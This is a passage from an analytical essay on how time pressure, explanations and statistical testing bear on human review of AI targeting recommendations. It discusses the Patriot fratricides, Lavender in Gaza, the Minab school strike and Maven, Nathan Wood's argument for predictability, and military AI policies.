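| Cases | Check 96 an hour properly and leave the other 24 waiting or unchecked |
| Items | Check four of the five items in every case |
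| Checking | Spend 12 seconds on each item instead of 15 |

A growing queue is easy to see, and a commander will probably ask about it. Skipped items and hurried glances leave no trace unless the software records what reviewers opened and for how long. Reviewers who are short of time will therefore tend to skip items or rush through them rather than let the queue grow.

Reading an explanation takes up part of the same 60 seconds. Suppose one of the five items would show that an alert is wrong, but reviewers don't know which. If they check four at random, they find it 80 per cent of the time. If they spend 15 seconds on an explanation first, they have time to check only three, and a random three would include it 60 per cent of the time. So the explanation is worth reading only if it leads them to that item in more than 80 per cent of such cases. An explanation that gives a false reason may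 do worse than a random choice, because it draws attention to the wrong item.

The reviewers also have less time per case than the average during busy periods. If 60 of the 120 cases arrive within ten minutes, they have 20 seconds for each. A quiet half-hour afterwards helps only if the cases can wait.

### Where the deadline comes from

A missile flying at 300 metres a second that appears 15 kilometres from a ship will arrive in 50 seconds, and the defence needs some of that time to intercept it. The crew can't extend this deadline, and adding reviewers would hardly help.

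A building on a target list will usually still be there the next day, so if a reviewer has only 60 seconds for it, the reason is the number of other cases in the queue. A commander can relieve that pressure by adding reviewers, postponing cases or setting the software to produce fewer recommendations. Reducing staff makes the pressure worse. If 20 people using Maven really match the output of a cell of more than 2,000, each case gets about a hundredth of the staff time it used to, and the checks will be worse unless software has taken over the right parts of the work.

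Mobile targets fall in between. A launcher may drive away or fire while analysts wait for a second image, so delay is risky, but a commander can weigh that risk.

Software can also create the urgency. In Airwars' story, the analyst has three minutes to review the evidence behind Christo's score, because a machine translation of his text message contained the words "launching soon" and triggered an emergency protocol. The analyst wants to question the translation, but the duty translator is unavailable. With little time left, the analyst skips the remaining evidence and confirms the score. Outside fiction too, one unchecked output could plausibly determine how long anyone has to check the others. A screen that imposes a deadline should therefore show what the deadline is based on, so that the analyst can question it too.

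The legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target allows for a lack of time. But a commander who caused the lack of time by accepting more recommendations than the staff could check would have a weaker excuse than a crew facing an incoming missile.

### Experiments that limit time

Researchers have studied time pressure and explanations together less often than separately. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) had people solve logic puzzles with an AI's help. Some participants saw the AI's advice from the start, others had to give their own answer first, and a third group had a mixture of the two. The researchers measured response time as well as accuracy because a slower answer can itself do harm, for example in an emergency room.

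Under time pressure, people who saw the advice from the start were significantly faster than those in the other two groups. In some circumstances they were just as accurate, so this arrangement was better in those cases. Asking people to answer first didn't clearly protect them from relying too much on the AI. Their overreliance rose marginally under time pressure, although Swaroop and colleagues think this depended on how rushed people were at each stage. People who tended to over-rely on the AI used each kind of help differently from others, so the best timing may vary from person to person.

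Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found a stronger reason to let people look before they see an aid's advice. Their participants inspected X-ray pictures of luggage for either 9 or 4.5 seconds, with a very reliable aid, a less reliable one or none. In one experiment, the advice came before the inspection, and having less time made people's decisions worse with or without an aid. In another, the advice came after the inspection, and having less time made decisions worse only for people without an aid. But people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

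These results are less contradictory than they look. Luggage screeners who look first still have a fixed few seconds with the picture, whereas people solving a puzzle can save time by accepting the AI's answer without reasoning for themselves. That works well when the AI is right. An army that wants independent checks has to stop its analysts from doing the same, so it must give them time to form their own view.

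Neither experiment establishes how much explanation people can use in a few seconds. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) comes closer. Its participants classified reviews as genuine or spam under different time limits, financial incentives and forms of explanation. Some combinations led people to use the AI's advice better and others worse, and no form of explanation helped under every kind of pressure. Classifying reviews is a low-stakes task, so which combinations helped probably matters less for targeting than the fact that the effects varied. A force can't assume that an explanation that worked in an unhurried trial will also work under time pressure.

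Older research on pilots suggests what a short message should contain. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that showed where the ice was, and nine had one that showed what to do. Pilots with either display did better than those with no aid when it was accurate, but worse when it was wrong, particularly if it gave commands. For an operator, "long shape, image 38 minutes old" is closer to the first kind of display, and "approve" to the second. The experiment didn't compare short and long time limits, but the participants were professionals doing something close to their real work, unlike those in most studies of AI advice.

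### The Patriot in 2003

In 2003, the Patriot air-defence system made two fatal attacks on friendly aircraft. It used hand-written rules, not a learned model, so the attacks show that time pressure can lead to fatal errors even when engineers can explain the software completely.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery near Iraq's border with Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. According to a summary of the board of inquiry's findings, published by the British Ministry of Defence in 2004, the system had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar and could have destroyed the battery. The Tornado did not answer the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, which limited the battery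 crew's view of what else was in the air.

According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. They followed the rules for self-defence and fired. If they had waited, the aircraft's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. But waiting would have been a serious mistake if the object had been a missile, and the crew had no way to know whether it was.

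The system classified the object as an anti-radiation missile because its flight met the criteria, which were broad. Displaying that reason during the minute would have been accurate but might have made the crew more confident in the classification. They also needed to know that a friendly aircraft could meet the same criteria. The board found that their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms.

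On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Headquarters ordered the launchers to be made ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, this was enough for it to fire. A warning that readying the launchers would make the system fire would have been more useful than an explanation of the track.

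A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also noted some 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot deployments. With so many chances for a battery to observe a friendly aircraft, even a very rare error was likely. This is the base-rate problem again, since crews expected missiles but mostly saw friendly aircraft.

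### Habsora and Lavender in Gaza

In November 2023 the Israeli military said that an AI system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", helped it produce targets quickly by making recommendations to analysts. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said that the military used to identify about 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that a new system produced 100 in a day. With the same number of analysts, each target would have received less than a seven-hundredth of the time it did before. But Kochavi did not say how many people checked the new targets, so the figures alone don't show that the checks became careless.

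The more serious allegations are about a different system, Lavender, which is said to have scored people instead of buildings. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a person before authorising an attack. One described himself as a "stamp of approval". They also said the military had checked a sample of several hundred cases by hand and found the system was right about 90 per cent of the time.

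The officers said the 20 seconds were mainly for confirming that the target was a man, because the armed groups' fighters are men. This check catches a woman marked by mistake, but it can't catch a male civilian who shares a name, a phone or a pattern of calls with a fighter. If the 90 per cent figure were right for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 of them would have been wrongly identified. If most of those were men, a check on sex would have missed most of the errors. At 20 seconds per person, one reviewer could check 180 people an hour. With five items of evidence to examine, the reviewer would have four seconds for each, hardly enough to open it.

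The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it did not use an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that its procedures required an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm.

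Outsiders can't settle this because the military has not released the logs that would show how long analysts spent on each person and what they opened. The six accounts deserve weight because they agree on important details and come from people who said they had taken part. But these people are unnamed, and their experience may not represent every unit or period of the war. The military's reply describes what its procedures require but doesn't establish whether people followed them under pressure.

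The scale of the destruction in Gaza doesn't show whether the targeting software was accurate. Project Ploughshares' *AI targeting in Gaza and beyond* asks why so many civilians have died if military AI is as precise as its supporters say, and finds it increasingly convincing that the technology doesn't live up to the hype. That may be right, but many civilians could also have died if the software was accurate and commanders accepted high civilian losses, or if it was poor and nobody had time to correct its errors.

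### The Iran campaign and the school in Minab

The US campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), an opinion article, says that the software supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes.

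A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US air strike hit the school in Minab with two cruise missiles on the first day, killing 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Other counts are higher, and AP (2026) reports that there is still no complete list of the dead.

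The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump told reporters, "I don't think it was us," and later said old intelligence or a US mistake was possible. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

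The error fairly clearly began with the outdated record in the military's main database, which listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to a guest commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, the targeting data was roughly nine years old. Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that satellite pictures had for years shown walls, separate entrances and a playground, and that at least some analysts noticed. Their information never reached the main database. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst's note went unseen because the military's systems did not exchange data.

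Accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed as more information has come out. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited sources who said that people had compiled the list over decades. He argued that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, since even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

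In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for Maven. According to EconoTimes's summary of the investigation, the site was among those Maven recommended for attack on the first day, and some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in its recommendations. It adds that work on proposed target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars, and that no specialist in preventing civilian harm assessed the site beforehand. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

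The two accounts are compatible. People left a wrong entry in a database, software passed it on quickly, and other people accepted it. How much the last two steps contributed is still disputed. The headline of *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, goes further than the evidence, but the article cites Bloomberg's reporting that some staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do in this case. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both statements are accurate, the staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility.

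The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, adds that senior commanders bypassed such warnings and approved the strikes. Two of his sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The warnings may have appeared in one program and never reached the people who worked in Maven, but this isn't clear from the public reports.

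A better screen might have saved the school if the people who approved the strike never saw how old the record was. If commanders saw the warning and went ahead, only more time or a rule blocking the strike would have made a difference.

The number of targets alone doesn't show that reviewers were rushed. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about 42 an hour. If 20 reviewers had been on duty throughout, each target could have had almost half an hour of one reviewer's time, and analysts had studied many of the sites long before the war. Albergotti's sources say people would also have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strikes and could have asked for a software comparison of old and new satellite pictures. Nobody has said publicly whether they did so for Minab.

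Civilian-harm specialists would have much less time per target. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift would have 43 seconds for each, while ten people sharing the work would have about seven minutes. Allam (2026) writes in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon's wider programme, launched in 2022, had called for mapping where civilians were in real time, but the administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told her that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced harm to civilians over the following year.

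On 16 September 2026, Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI and human rights, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). It heard from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other witnesses. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that the witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports. The witness list included nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was unlikely to establish what anyone saw on a screen before the Minab strike.

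The Pentagon says that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own and that commanders make the decisions. Retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final call in this case too. Neither statement includes how long that person had or what information they used. The Pentagon's inquiry might establish both, but the Pentagon had not published the findings by 23 October.

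### Explaining the system before the mission

Teaching operators in advance what holds for many cases takes little time. A one-hour briefing for two reviewers takes 7,200 seconds of their combined time, or 7.5 seconds per case over an eight-hour shift with 960 cases. That is half the time it takes to check one item. A briefing also lets operators ask questions and practise on false alarms beforehand, as the Patriot crew should have done.

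When the threat sets the deadline, most of the explanation has to happen before the engagement. The RUSI commentary similarly notes that commanders can deliberate in advance about what a crew may attack and then delegate the decision, so the crew can act quickly without losing the commanders' deliberation. It argues that in the Iran campaign, the pace of operations had crowded out the deliberation itself.

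A reviewer can't learn from a briefing that a particular record is nine years old, and the briefing may be wrong after a model update. It works best as preparation for reading a few facts about the individual case.

### A few cues at the moment of decision

With 60 seconds, a reviewer might have time to read two or three short lines and still check most of the evidence. The lines should differ between cases and point to something the reviewer can do. For a building, "Use last verified: nine years ago" and "Civilian-harm review: none" would usually be more useful than a heat map. The line "military facility, high confidence" would add little and could do harm if wrong.

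The experiments give some support for having reviewers examine the image before they see the advice, when the image contains enough information to decide. In missile defence, the advice has to come first because there is no time to spare. Designers will have to test the order under realistic time limits, since most of the evidence comes from studies of luggage screening, puzzles and aircraft icing.

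A cue must also affect what people do when they are in a hurry. If CNN's sources are right, users could bypass the warnings about old intelligence in Iran. The software could instead hold a case until someone records a new check, or until a named commander overrides the warning and gives a reason. This would work well if only a few records were old, but if half of them were, commanders would either stop the campaign or override the warning hundreds of times, and they would probably start copying the same reason from one case to the next.

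Since the strike, the military and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World. The software can now recheck the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether civilians use a building. The military has also added more public information to the targeting process and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets. These changes could work like adding reviewers, and software that compares satellite pictures doesn't get tired. But if the checking software uses the same outdated database as the first program, it will repeat the mistake and appear to confirm it. Maven also can't correct the main intelligence databases, so unless someone updates the record, the same warning may come back.

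### A full record afterwards

The system can store any information that doesn't fit into a 60-second review. The most useful records for monitoring time pressure are simple: when the case arrived, when each reviewer opened it, which items they looked at and for how long, and which warnings they dismissed. A force could compare these times with its time budget every day, without waiting for a disaster. If reviewers approve most cases in 20 seconds when a proper check takes 75, the commander knows that most approved cases aren't being properly checked. Reviewers might respond by leaving items open while they do something else, so the times are better for finding a problem than for proving that there is none.

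The record helps only if it reaches people who can use it. Cohen reports that the first two stages of the usual damage assessment after the Minab strike took less than a week and indicated US responsibility. But by early July commanders had not ordered the third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. His sources said that Central Command had also "locked down" interviews with service members involved in the strike, although these could have helped commanders who were still attacking targets in Iran. A US official, however, said that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and took longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers. Even if that is right, people choosing targets in the meantime can't learn from an investigation that takes months unless someone passes on its findings early.

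### Slowing doubtful cases

Reviewers can spend less time on clear cases and more on the rest. Two reviewers have 7,200 seconds between them in an hour. If they spend 45 seconds on each of 100 clear cases, they have 2,700 seconds left for the other 20, or 135 seconds each. That is enough for all five items and another minute of checking, but the clear cases get only three items each.

The age of the record, a conflict between two sources and a missing check would be better triggers for marking a case as doubtful than the system's own confidence. In the beer-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues, most of the AI's errors were in the low-confidence half, but a classifier can also be confidently wrong, and a database entry that reads "Revolutionary Guard facility" contains no sign of doubt. On confidence alone, Minab might well have counted as a clear case. Adding a few randomly chosen cases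 to the doubtful ones would help a force find out what its triggers miss.

Missile defence crews can rarely slow down. They can sometimes respond in another way, such as by warning an aircraft by radio or moving the ship, but a rule that allows an extra minute for doubtful objects would not help if the missile arrives in 50 seconds.

### Limiting the number of cases

A commander can also start from the time a proper check takes and work out how many cases the staff can handle:

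cases per hour = 3,600 × number of reviewers / seconds per proper check

Two reviewers who spend 75 seconds on each case can check 96 cases an hour. The commander can then limit the software to passing on that many, or find more reviewers. If language models raise Maven's daily capacity fivefold, as Katrina Manson has reported, five times as many reviewers will be needed, unless they can check each case faster without doing it worse.

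A slow campaign can also lead to deaths. Launchers that survive the first night may fire on cities the next morning, and a concentrated opening attack may shorten a war. This is a serious argument for attacking mobile launchers quickly, but a much weaker one for fixed buildings, which analysts can check before a war starts and again while aircraft attack other targets. The school in Minab stood on a site that had been in military records for years, so its reviewers were not as short of time as the Patriot crew.

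A limit can also depend on results. Hudson complains that no rule requires the Pentagon, after grave harm to civilians, to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. A general pause would be hard to accept in the middle of a war, especially for air defence. A narrower rule might be workable. After a strike on a school, it would suspend attacks on fixed targets whose records were as old as the school's until someone had looked at recent pictures of them.

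## Whether tested predictability can replace explanation

A commander could enforce such a suspension without knowing how the software chose its targets. Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks that people can use military AI in general responsibly if they can predict what it will do, and that they can often predict this without knowing why it does it. If he is right, armed forces should put most of their effort into testing and training, which they already know how to do, and less into explanations that may not accurately describe how the model works.

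### Wood's argument

In his 2024 article, Wood begins with the autonomous weapons already in service, most of which contain no opaque AI. A soldier who knows when such a weapon works and when it doesn't can use it properly without an explanation for each engagement. Some newer systems are opaque, but only where Wood thinks opacity does little harm. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, AI pilots outperformed human pilots in several respects. Their manoeuvres were probably impossible to explain fully, but Wood thinks a fighter jet in close combat is unlikely to attack the wrong target.

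For other opaque systems, Wood asks who could use an explanation, and when. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read one. An explanation given beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and light in which the weapon might encounter an object, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete. If a person can still intervene, a bad explanation may mislead them. In an example Wood takes from Rudin, the heat map showing why a classifier might call a picture a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the one showing why it might call that picture a transverse flute. An operator who has watched the system do well may take either map as a justification.

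He also worries that a force with explainable systems may assume that someone trained on one of them can operate another, or that anyone who reads the explanations carefully can operate one. Explainability would then become a "check box" that lets the force use systems nobody really knows how to handle. The experiments in which explanations led people to accept wrong answers give this worry some support, though they tested individuals and not whether armies cut back on training.

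Wood would rather have "handlers", like those who work with combat assault dogs. A well-trained dog is generally predictable but can still do something unwanted, and its handler learns when to expect that. He thinks the handler will usually predict the dog better than an animal psychologist who knows more about why dogs behave as they do. His own dog, Buddy, has six kinds of sniffing, one of which means Buddy has smelled food and Wood should put him on the leash. Wood could tell a stranger that this kind is faster and more frantic, but the stranger wouldn't know the other kinds to compare it with. An operator who reads that a score depended on "an unusually long shape" has the same difficulty if they haven't seen the usual shapes.

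Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, says this would require handlers to take part in training the system, learn what data it uses and what mistakes it makes, and try to trick or break it. They would also have a say in retraining it after a failure. This would teach them a lot about the system in general, including some of the reasons for its mistakes. So Wood is less opposed to explanation than he first appears. He mainly objects to explaining a single output to someone in the field who doesn't know the system.

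The comparison with dogs has limits, several of which Wood lists himself. A frightened dog makes a mistake on one occasion, but bad or deliberately poisoned training data can cause the same mistake in every copy of a program. Networked weapons can also spread an error among themselves. Wood now concedes that pet owners don't always predict their animals well, and that predicting a system takes some technical knowledge as well as familiarity. He adds that explanations could help a handler who already knows the system or dull the handler's instincts, and that only research on real teams can settle which. A handler can also see a dog hesitate, but a classifier may give the same confidence score, say 0.81, to a familiar launcher and to an object unlike anything in its training data.

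### Medicines that nobody could explain

In medicine, defenders of opaque AI similarly argue that regulators should require proof that a system is accurate at a specific task, and limit it to that task, instead of requiring it to be explainable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure how lithium stabilises mood. They relied on evidence that patients got better. Plausible explanations have also sometimes led to harmful treatment. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

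A model's tested predictability applies only to the task on which it was tested. The model that associated asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia was correct about the patients in its data, because hospitals had sent those with asthma straight to intensive care. It could predict who would die under the usual treatment, but it would have been dangerous as a guide to who needed treatment. Similarly, a model trained on past lists of suspects might predict very accurately whom analysts would nominate, but that accuracy wouldn't show how many of those people were fighters.

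Blackman (2025), reviewing the medical debate, finds a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation. Wood (2026) comes close to the opposite conclusion for war, arguing in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that decision support can be the greater hazard because its users may hand their judgement over to it, whereas someone who launches an autonomous weapon has to think the whole attack through in advance.

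The work itself may explain part of the difference. A doctor who doubts a program's diagnosis can usually order another test and see the patient again next week, whereas an analyst with a queue of targets may be unable to gather more evidence or look again later. A commander also has more control over what a system encounters than a hospital has over its patients, and can send an autonomous weapon where there is little except enemy armour.

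Testing also suits drugs better than targeting software, because a drug's formula stays the same after approval, while a learning system can change. Adversaries can also study the system's test results and change their appearance in response.

### How many tests are enough

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, give a standard formula for a test that a system passes without a single failure:

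N = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

Here p is the failure rate that testers want to rule out, c is the confidence they want and N is the number of trials. A system that fails at rate p has a chance of (1 − p)^N of completing N independent trials without a failure, and the formula gives the N at which that chance falls to 1 − c. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need 2,995 trials without a failure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, gives the shortcut that after n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

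| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| about 30,000 | 0.01% |

If the system fails once, testers need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim of 1 in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), which uses a more cautious method, also finds that one additional failure greatly increases the number of trials needed.

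Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how often the system has a chance to fail. A ship's defences may engage only a few objects in a year. Software that scans 50,000 civilian vehicles a day could wrongly flag 50 of them daily and still meet the standard.

The trials also have to be independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-or an operator, and the same is true of pictures. If testers photograph 30 vehicles 100 times each, and the system always treats a given vehicle the same way, they have 30 independent trials instead of 3,000. The upper limit is then 9.5 per cent. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) raises a related doubt about a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software learned from more than 800,000 frames. That many frames would make between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of video. The developers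 probably chose still images with care, as the paper accepts, but the large number of frames is weak evidence that they were varied.

A system can also pass a test by being too cautious. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues tested software that estimates customers' ages at shop checkouts. After the test, they set its threshold at the level where it caught every customer under 18. In a simulation with 600 under-18s, this threshold also flagged 29 per cent of the adults. Testers of targeting systems therefore have to report both misses and false alarms, and should fix the threshold beforehand, because choosing it afterwards can make the result look too good.

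### Beyond the tested conditions

A failure rate applies to the conditions in which testers measured it. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) expresses this as a sum:

overall failure rate = (rate inside the tested scope × share of cases inside) + (rate outside × share outside)

One example is software that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. If the software misses fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 representative pictures, its developers can be 99.99 per cent confident that it misses at most 0.2 per cent of stop signs. But this result applies only to German streets.

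A targeting system might fail in 0.1 per cent of cases inside its tested scope. If 5 per cent of the cases in the field fall outside that scope and the system gets a fifth of those wrong, its overall failure rate is about 1.1 per cent, 11 times the tested figure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often don't follow the same distribution as the cases a system meets in operation. Because collecting and labelling enough suitable test cases takes a long time, the paper recommends generating simulations as well.

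Tests can easily miss rare situations. If one encounter in 10,000 involves an ambulance with a long ladder on its roof, there is a 74 per cent chance that 3,000 randomly chosen trials won't include any. Testers can stage the situation, but only if they think of it. As *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) points out, nobody can test every condition.

An enemy makes this much worse, because the formula assumes that failures are random, and an enemy who discovers the one disguise in 1,000 that works can put it on every launcher. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) says that tests of military AI have to include changed conditions and inputs crafted to confuse the system, but testers can try only the tricks they know about. A model update can also invalidate the result, because testers ran the 2,995 trials on the earlier version.

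Understanding the model can reduce the amount of testing needed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a statistical method, developed for self-driving cars, in which testers start from how confident they already are that the failure rate is low. If they have good grounds for high confidence, they can reduce testing to a feasible level. Analyzing what the model responds to could provide such grounds. If engineers can show that a classifier relies on the launch tube and ignores the concrete pad, they have some reason to expect it to work in a forest. Wood would probably agree, since he thinks explanations are most useful to designers.

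### The case in front of the operator

Even a perfectly designed test can't identify which of the next 1,000 outputs will be wrong. That may not matter to someone choosing between two missile-defence systems, but it matters a great deal to an operator assessing one person or building, because the law requires a check of that particular target. A commentary in Responsible Statecraft says that officers who approve an AI-generated target are "ratifying a recommendation whose premises they cannot inspect". Human Rights Watch wants states to require both predictability and explainability in all military systems, so it evidently doesn't think one can replace the other.

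But the commentary also cites a 2023 study that found that even developers with full access to a model couldn't reliably work out which features had led to a given classification. This also weakens the case for explanation, because if developers can't reliably identify those features, an explanation on the operator's screen may only appear to show them.

An explanation can still be useful by showing that a case lies outside the tested range. For example, testers might have tried a system on vehicles in open country, while today's alert comes from a city street. If the explanation shows that the score depended on the edge of a shop awning, the operator knows not to rely on the test record. One of Wood's handlers might have been suspicious anyway, but a newly posted analyst might not. Software could also give this warning without explaining the label, by measuring how much the picture differs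 from the test pictures. Testers would then have to measure how often the software failed to give the warning.

A sceptic can answer that the operator should check the target instead of the model. If someone had compared the record of the school in Minab with a recent photograph, they could have found the error without knowing how Maven ranks targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes software for this kind of check. Palantir's Target Workbench, which the US Air Force uses, can search text and other unstructured data for signs that an attack would endanger civilians or civilian infrastructure. If the search finds such signs, the commander has reason to stop, whatever led to the recommendation. Finding none is much weaker evidence that civilians are safe, because the search may have missed the right document or there may not be one.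 This description of the tool also comes largely from the company, and the tool itself needs testing.

The sceptic seems mostly right about decisions to attack. Evidence about the target can reveal a mistake even when the model's explanation looks sensible, and a faithful explanation of a wrong answer doesn't supply the right one. But the evidence has to be independent of what the software used. To judge that, an analyst needs at least a list of the model's inputs and their sources, though not an account of how the network weighted them.

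### Where each side is right

Wood's argument works best for weapons that attack a narrow type of military object where civilians are unlikely to be, and that engineers can test in large numbers. Missile defence at sea is the clearest case. He also describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a heavy farm vehicle. A commander could restrict it to night-time use away from building sites, or add a camera and require all the sensors to agree. To do either, the commander has to know that the weapon can mistake a bulldozer for a tank, but doesn't need to know how the software makes that mistake. Wood and colleagues similarly think that "last mile" autonomy, in which a weapon completes an attack within limits people have already set, mainly raises questions of reliability.

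His critics are right about lists of suspected people. Testers can't easily establish which people on such a list are fighters, the people on it differ in ways that an average hides, and there is usually time to check. Wood's recent work partly supports them. He and his colleagues consider software that recommends targets more fraught than software that only processes intelligence, because it lets people hand over the decision about whom to attack. Even so, the analyst needs evidence about the person more than an account of the network's calculation.

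Vehicle recognition for analysts falls between these cases. Testers can collect thousands of pictures of launchers and lorries, which makes a test record useful, but the vehicles are often among civilians and the enemy has reason to disguise them. An operator needs the record to judge how often alerts are wrong, and a second source to decide whether a particular alert is right. An explanation helps if it shows that the record doesn't apply to that alert. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* also argues that a system is reliable only for a given task and a given user, so test results from experienced crews may not hold for new ones.

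Wood excludes systems that keep learning while in use from his argument, and says they are likely to be among those that nobody should deploy.

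## How states have written the requirement and how it can be tested

States face the same choice between predictability and explanation when they write rules for these systems. Most have avoided choosing by requiring that people "understand" the system, usually with a qualifier like "appropriately". A supplier can hardly fail such a requirement until someone specifies who has to understand what and how to test that understanding.

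### National and alliance policies

| Text | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Interfaces that are "readily understandable to trained operators" and give feedback on the system's status | Binding inside the Pentagon |
| Pentagon AI principles (2020) | "Appropriate understanding" among relevant staff, with methods and data sources they can audit | Internal policy |
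| NATO AI principles (2021) | Applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Political commitment by members |
| UK defence AI principles (2022), which JSP 936 (2024) puts into practice | Systems and outputs that are "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" | Binding inside the Ministry of Defence |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Development that defence staff can audit, and users who know the system's capabilities and limits | Political commitment |
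| EU AI Act (2024) | Nothing, for systems with an exclusively military purpose | Law, with a military exemption |

The US directive is the most concrete about operators. It requires an interface they can understand, realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and more tests after changes to a system. But an interface can be understandable without explaining the system's decisions. An operator who reads "launcher, 81 per cent" on a screen still doesn't know why the system chose that label. The directive is about weapon systems, so it also doesn't clearly cover software such as Maven when it only recommends targets.

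NATO has a principle called "Explainability and Traceability", but its text is mostly about methods and procedures for review, and members can do much of the checking themselves. A member could probably meet the principle by giving its own reviewers good documentation, even if operators saw only a score.

Britain's wording goes further because it covers outputs as well as systems and requires designers to build in the means of understanding them. It comes closest to requiring a reason for each recommendation, but it leaves each project to decide which individuals are relevant and how much understanding is appropriate.

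The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration doesn't mention explainability. It relies on testing for well-defined uses, development that staff can audit, and training that prepares users for automation bias. Wood would probably consider these measures sufficient.

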